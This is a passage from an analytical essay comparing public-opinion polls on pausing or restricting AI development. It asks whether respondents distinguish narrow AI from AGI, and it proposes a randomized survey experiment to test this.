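These answers show that people don't think AI is equally good at everything. But YouGov asked about "AI" throughout, so the answers don't show whether people know that separate systems do these jobs. A person could give the same answers while imagining a single machine that is good at forecasting and bad at surgery.

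In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 57% of 1,330 adults surveyed in February and March expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research over the next ten years, while only 17% expected a positive effect on the United States overall. This is consistent with support for keeping medical AI and restricting the rest, but the 57% may have been thinking of general models that do research, which a pause would affect, or of narrow tools, which it mostly wouldn't.

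A Swiss survey suggests that opinions about general-purpose AI may carry over to other kinds of AI. In *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025) asked about 1,500 people in early 2022 and another 1,500 in mid-2023 whether it was acceptable to use AI for seven kinds of decision. Both groups first read the same definition of AI, with examples such as self-driving cars and personalised recommendations. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, and acceptance fell for four of the seven decisions. Overall, the share who found AI "not acceptable at all" rose from 23% to 30%.

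ChatGPT did not make the older tools worse, so some people may have judged them by the new one. They might also have worried, reasonably, that organisations would now use chatbots for these decisions. News coverage of AI also increased greatly over the same period, so the survey can't isolate the cause.

### Knowledge and support for restrictions

Bryson Gillette also quizzed its respondents on what AI could already do. People who scored well were more cautious. For instance, 79% of high scorers thought the potential extinction of humanity was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of low scorers.

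People who said they had advanced or expert knowledge of AI were less cautious, with 46% supporting unrestricted development, compared with 39% of low scorers on the quiz. Some of these self-described experts work in technology and may gain from its growth, while others may overestimate what they know. High scorers were more educated than average, so the quiz results don't prove that learning about AI makes people want to restrict it. Someone can know that AI can deceive people, which was one of the questions, without knowing which kinds of AI a pause would stop.

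### What the polls asked people to pause

A few days after the 2023 pause letter, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults about "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". The question mentioned that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter and feared "profound risks to society and humanity". Sixty-nine percent supported a pause and 13% opposed it. "Some kinds" is accurate but vague, since respondents could take it to mean frontier models or any other AI they disliked.

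Later that April, YouGov tested whether the mention of technology leaders had influenced people's answers by randomly giving 1,000 adult citizens one of three versions of the question. The version without that mention got 57% support, the original got 61%, and a version that added the critics' arguments got 60%. Only about 330 people saw each version, so the poll could easily have missed a real difference of five points. All three versions referred to "some kinds of AI development", so the poll didn't test how naming AGI would affect support.

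Support for the original wording had fallen by eight points within about a week. The second poll asked about human extinction before it asked about the pause, and it sampled only citizens. Some of the fall may be chance, but it is a reason not to read much into small differences between polls. That same month, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 2,444 adults about a pause on certain kinds of AI research and found only 51% support and 25% opposition. It used more neutral wording and let people choose a neutral answer.

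Other polls have covered more powerful systems. One AIMS statement, reproduced in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), favoured "banning the development of artificial general intelligence that is smarter than humans". In 2023, 63% supported this ban, and 69% supported a six-month pause on AI development. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports that, when asked about AI that can "outperform humans at most tasks", 67% of 1,509 adults polled in the summer of 2025 favoured a temporary pause until stronger regulations were in place.

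In its survey *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), the Future of Life Institute asked the same people about both levels of AI. It found that 57% thought expert-level AI should never be developed or should wait until it was safe and controllable, and 64% thought the same of superhuman AI. The share who said "never" rose more, from 17% for expert-level AI to 30% for superhuman AI.

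In this comparison, both descriptions mentioned benefits, but the one for expert-level AI mentioned "significant risks", while the one for superhuman AI mentioned "extreme risks" and said that superhuman AI might follow expert-level AI within weeks. Some of the seven-point difference may therefore come from these details rather than the level of AI.

A year later, Bryson Gillette asked 1,000 registered voters about companies building superintelligent AI, which it defined as smarter than humans at nearly everything. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reports that 58% were opposed.

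Some of the most widely reported polls don't specify a kind of AI. The Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 adults from a randomly recruited panel in September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% gave that answer, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) adds that 27% thought the speed was about right. In the spring 2026 poll by YouGov, 46% expected AI to have negative effects on society and 31% expected positive ones. These results are good evidence of unease, but people can think AI is moving too fast without wanting a pause. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* summarises its September poll as showing that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

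The table compares these polls. "For" means support for the restriction, or the view that AI is developing too fast.

| Poll | What it asked about | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, early April 2023 | Six-month pause on "some kinds of AI development" | 69% | 13% |
| YouGov, later in April 2023 | The same, in three wordings | 57–61% | 19–22% |
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | Pause on certain kinds of AI research | 51% | 25% |
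| AIMS, 2023 | Ban on smarter-than-human AGI | 63% | Not given |
| Verasight, 2025 | Pause on AI that outperforms humans at most tasks | 67% | 16% |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | No expert-level AI, at least until it is safe | 57% | 17% |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | No superhuman AI, at least until it is safe | 64% | 16% |
| Bryson Gillette, 2026 | Opposition to companies building superintelligent AI | 58% | Not given |
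| AP-NORC, 2026 | Whether AI is developing too fast | 64% | 35% (about right or too slow) |

Support is between 51% and 69% whether the question names superintelligence, AGI or some kinds of AI, and it doesn't clearly rise with the power of the system. People may not distinguish between these systems, or they may do so and still want to restrict all of them.

The 2018 survey comes closer to comparing narrow with general AI. It defined AI as "computer systems that perform tasks or make decisions that usually require human intelligence", and gave examples such as translation and disease diagnosis, which were then narrow uses. The same 2,000 people also answered questions about "high-level machine intelligence", a term close to AGI. *Additional data analysis results* shows that average support for developing it was 0.24 points lower than for AI on a five-point scale, as if about a quarter of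 people had moved down one step and everyone else had given the same answer twice. The public did distinguish the two, but much less sharply than Aguirre or Ralston would. The survey took place before ChatGPT, so the difference may have changed since.

### What people could choose instead

The AI Policy Institute, which favours binding rules for advanced AI, gave people a choice between policies. It polled 1,007 likely voters from opt-in online panels in June 2026, and presented most policies alongside the strongest objection to them. One option was a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports three of the results:

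- Mandatory safety standards beat no regulation by 78% to 8%.
- The temporary ban beat no regulation by 63% to 17%.
- Mandatory standards beat the ban by 66% to 21%.

A campaigner could truthfully say that 63% of voters preferred a ban, and an opponent that only 21% did. A ban is evidently many people's second choice. The standards were also an attractive alternative because they were supposed to prevent AI from helping to make biological weapons or escaping human control. Anyone who believed they could do this had little reason to want a ban as well. Supporters of a pause would reply that nobody yet knows how to write such standards.

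The same poll included a cleaner test, on local data centres. 57% chose to ban data centres when the alternative was a data centre with no AI-specific rules, but only 38% did when the alternative was one with safeguards. The wording of the ban was identical, so the 19-point fall came from the alternative. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, replacing expert-level AI with superhuman AI raised opposition by seven points. The two polls covered different subjects, but so far the alternatives offered seem to matter more than the kind of AI named.

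Questions that offer no alternative can also inflate support. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. People can agree with a statement like this without having to give anything up. In the 2023 AIMS survey, 71% supported government regulation to slow AI down, but 37% agreed with a statement opposing such regulation. Those figures add up to more than 100%, so some people probably agreed with both.

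### The experiment that would settle it

No published experiment appears to have asked about a pause and changed only the word "AI" to "AGI" or "superintelligence". Several have changed something similar:

- The 2018 survey randomly asked whether AI, robots or both needed careful management. More than 80% agreed, and the wording made no significant difference.
- *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (2021) tested whether these three names affected how people judged software that makes decisions.
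- Trippenbach and colleagues, in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), tested messages about different risks on 1,063 people, but didn't compare kinds of AI.
- *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) randomly gave people articles about either language models or recommendation systems, and measured their views before and after. This comes closest to comparing general with narrow AI. However, whole articles differ in many ways, so the name of the technology would be only one possible cause of any effect.

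Pollsters may have avoided the question because it sounds technical. Eileen Yam, who studies public attitudes to science at the Pew Research Center, told 80,000 Hours that her team sticks to broad attitudes and avoids terms such as "algorithmic bias".

A better experiment would ask each person about a six-month pause on developing one of four things, chosen at random: "AI", "AI that does only one job", "artificial general intelligence" or "superintelligence". Half of each group would say whether they supported or opposed the pause, while the other half would choose between the pause and mandatory safety standards. This would separate the effect of the kind of AI named from the effect of offering an alternative.

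That makes eight groups. If support is around 60%, the number of people needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference is

n = 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.05² ≈ 1,500

or about 12,000 people altogether. YouGov surveyed far more than that in April 2023.

The experiment would also have to ask every participant whether they thought the pause would stop, for example, a tumour detector, a weather model or the next version of ChatGPT. Equal support for pausing "AI" and "AGI" wouldn't prove that people confuse them, because some may understand the difference and want to pause both. Confusion would be clearest in people who supported a pause on AGI, believed it would stop the tumour detector, and changed their minds when they learned that it wouldn't.

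Even less is known about legislators, who would have to write the law. None of these polls surveyed them, and the available evidence is indirect. For example, an earlier version of New York's RAISE bill didn't require a model to be general. The omission was corrected in time, but the correction doesn't show how many of the people who voted for either version understood the difference.
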